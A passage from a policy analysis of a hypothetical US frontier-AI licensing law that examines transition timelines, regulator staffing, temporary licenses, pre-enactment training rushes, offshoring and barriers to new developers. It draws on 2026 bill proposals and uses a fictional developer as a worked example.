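By these figures, a delay of sixty days is tolerable, although the result depends on when the period begins. Three days after the first period in the table ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record by another 2.3 points.

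By day 180, a review of a single model would be partly out of date. If the law had passed on January 1, 2026, a new model would have become the best on the market four times before the first decisions were due. The regulator would do better to approve the developer's testing and security methods along with the model, and require a shorter filing for each successor. Even that would be a lot of work, since Epoch AI lists seven new Anthropic models between February 5 and July 24, 2026, or about one every four weeks.

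Eighteen months is too long to leave a strong model unreviewed. A gain of 21 points is slightly more than the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). The regulator's day 0 standards would apply to models that far beyond anything its staff had tested. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If the law had passed that January, Astra would have come out on day 245, with ten months of the transition left.

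If Tamarack finished run C on day 48 and held the model until day 180, the frontier would advance about 5 points on this scale while it waited. If it instead stopped for 180 days, it would lose about 7 points of progress relative to a competitor the law did not cover.

The index is only a rough guide to risk, because a model's average score can rise slightly while its ability to carry out cyberattacks jumps. The trend also describes an industry without interim limits, so developers under the hypothetical law would probably advance more slowly. But 14 points a year may understate the pace since the summer of 2026. Epoch AI changed its method on November 4, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

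### How published proposals order the same steps

The closest published plan is in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025). Ayobami argues that sudden enforcement would be disruptive and lead to compliance failures, and proposes three phases instead. In the first, developers would learn what they had to register and report, without facing penalties. In the second, they would test their models against common risk levels while the regulator accredited outside auditors. Licenses and penalties would begin in the third.

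This order gives the regulator time to learn, but Tamarack could finish run C and sell the result in the first phase. The hypothetical law instead imposes limits on day 0, before the regulator has written its standards, so the limits have to be crude. Ayobami would also require a license only for models with a high potential for catastrophe, such as one that could automate all of AI research, so Model A would probably never need one.

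The Center for AI Policy (2025), an advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible AI Act. A developer would need a permit to deploy a frontier model, and independent auditors would first have to confirm that its safeguards were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards. The group's 2024 version had separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment, so the 2025 bill appears to put more of the burden on deployment. It would also compensate innocent parties when the government used its emergency powers, which would remove much of the constitutional risk in shutting down a lawful product.

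The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead stop advanced development before the regulator exists. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. If the regulator read those terms broadly, Tamarack could lose Model B without any review of its safeguards.

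Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the head of the new department would have complete access to developers' data centers and computer systems, and could change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology improved. An adjustable definition would keep the law up to date, but a developer starting a training run could not be sure whether the law would cover it by the end. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. By November, Wilkins described it as gaining support among Democrats, who were about to take the majority.

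Other proposals would let the government act against particular models without first licensing the whole industry. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would combine this power with a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. In July, Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Incumbents would need little transition to such powers, because nothing changes for them until the government issues an order.

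The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals from two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. The Institute also says that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on, including the bodies that would assess models, does not exist yet.

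### Too few inspectors

The hypothetical law has the same weakness. Suppose eight companies register three models or runs each, and each review takes six people eight weeks. The 24 reviews would take 1,152 person-weeks. To finish them all between day 60 and day 180, the regulator would need 68 reviewers. If it decided only the ten riskiest cases by day 180, it would need 28 reviewers until then, and 13 could finish the other 14 cases by month 18. New models would add to the workload. Smith notes that machine learning expertise is concentrated in companies and universities, with little in the federal government.

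The best remedy is therefore to review cases in order of risk and charge license fees that let the regulator pay salaries close to the industry's. Private auditors could handle older models such as Model A. However, the regulator would be hiring people from the companies it oversees, and auditors might go easy on clients who pay them. Rules against reviewing a recent employer would help, but they would shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

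### Temporary licenses that never end

A regulator that falls behind will want to keep extending temporary licenses, as the Federal Radio Commission did for ships and amateurs. The hypothetical law allows one 60-day extension for each model. After that the temporary license lapses, and Tamarack must stop using the model until the regulator decides. The interim limits also give the developer a reason to want the review finished, because they prevent it from training anything larger.

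The law could let a released model stay on sale after a lapse if it had passed a basic test, while unreleased models remained locked. That would protect Model A's customers from the government's delays and keep most of the pressure on the regulator. It would not stop Congress from extending the deadline, as it did for unlisted stocks in 1936.

### A rush before the cutoff

The backdated cutoff is the best protection against a rush to start large runs. Suppose a rival of Tamarack had never trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations and began a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations 50 days before enactment. It would have to stop the run at 10²⁷. Because the rival missed the cutoff by only ten days, the regulator would probably need the power to grant exceptions for real hardship.

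Developers can also guess that a bill is coming. Sanders announced the superintelligence bill on September 3, 2026, and released it with Casar on September 23. A cutoff on the release date would have given developers 20 days to start large runs. A cutoff on the announcement date would have closed that gap, but companies would have had to comply with a rule before its text was public. The hold on finished models reduces this problem because a developer that rushed to start a run would still need approval to use the result.

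### Work moved abroad

Tamarack could try to avoid the license by moving its next run to a data center in another country or having a foreign subsidiary do the training. Ayobami recognizes this danger but leaves it for future work. The most practical remedy is to require a license to sell to American customers, wherever the model was trained, and to hold the parent company responsible for its subsidiaries. A developer that depends on American revenue would then gain little by moving its training abroad.

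This would not bind a foreign company with enough customers elsewhere, and American users would lose access to its models unless it applied for a license. It would also be hard to keep out a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. An American model had first passed that score in March, a little over four months earlier. If American developers stopped for 180 days and Chinese ones continued at the usual pace, the American lead on this measure would probably disappear. This estimate is rough because Kimi K3's score has a margin of error of more than two points in either direction.

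An international agreement would deal with this directly. The superintelligence bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek one. Casar said that some people, including in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. The objection applies much more strongly to stopping all runs than to inspection or a short hold, which would delay American developers far less. An agreement looked unlikely in September 2026, when President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

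### Barriers to new developers

The interim limits favor the largest incumbents. Tamarack may start another run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations while it waits, but a new company has no earlier run, so it may not cross the threshold. Smith warns that excessively complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies, and a ceiling based on the size of past runs would do so even if the rules were simple.

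The law could instead cap every company's training runs at the size of the largest one under way at the cutoff, and offer newcomers temporary licenses on the same terms as incumbents. It could also reserve some reviewers for newcomers' applications. But the regulator would then have more large runs to inspect in the months when it was least ready, and smaller incumbents could increase their runs to the size of the leader's.

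Another approach is to exempt smaller developers. The Center for AI Policy would exempt those that spend less than $1 billion on training. This would spare most new companies, but if the regulator counted each run separately, it would also exempt Tamarack's $600 million run. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models would fall below the threshold. Ayobami would let the regulator include particular projects that used as few as 10²⁴ operations, such as those focused on advanced cyberattacks. This would catch some cheap but dangerous models, but it would leave many small companies unsure whether they need to comply.
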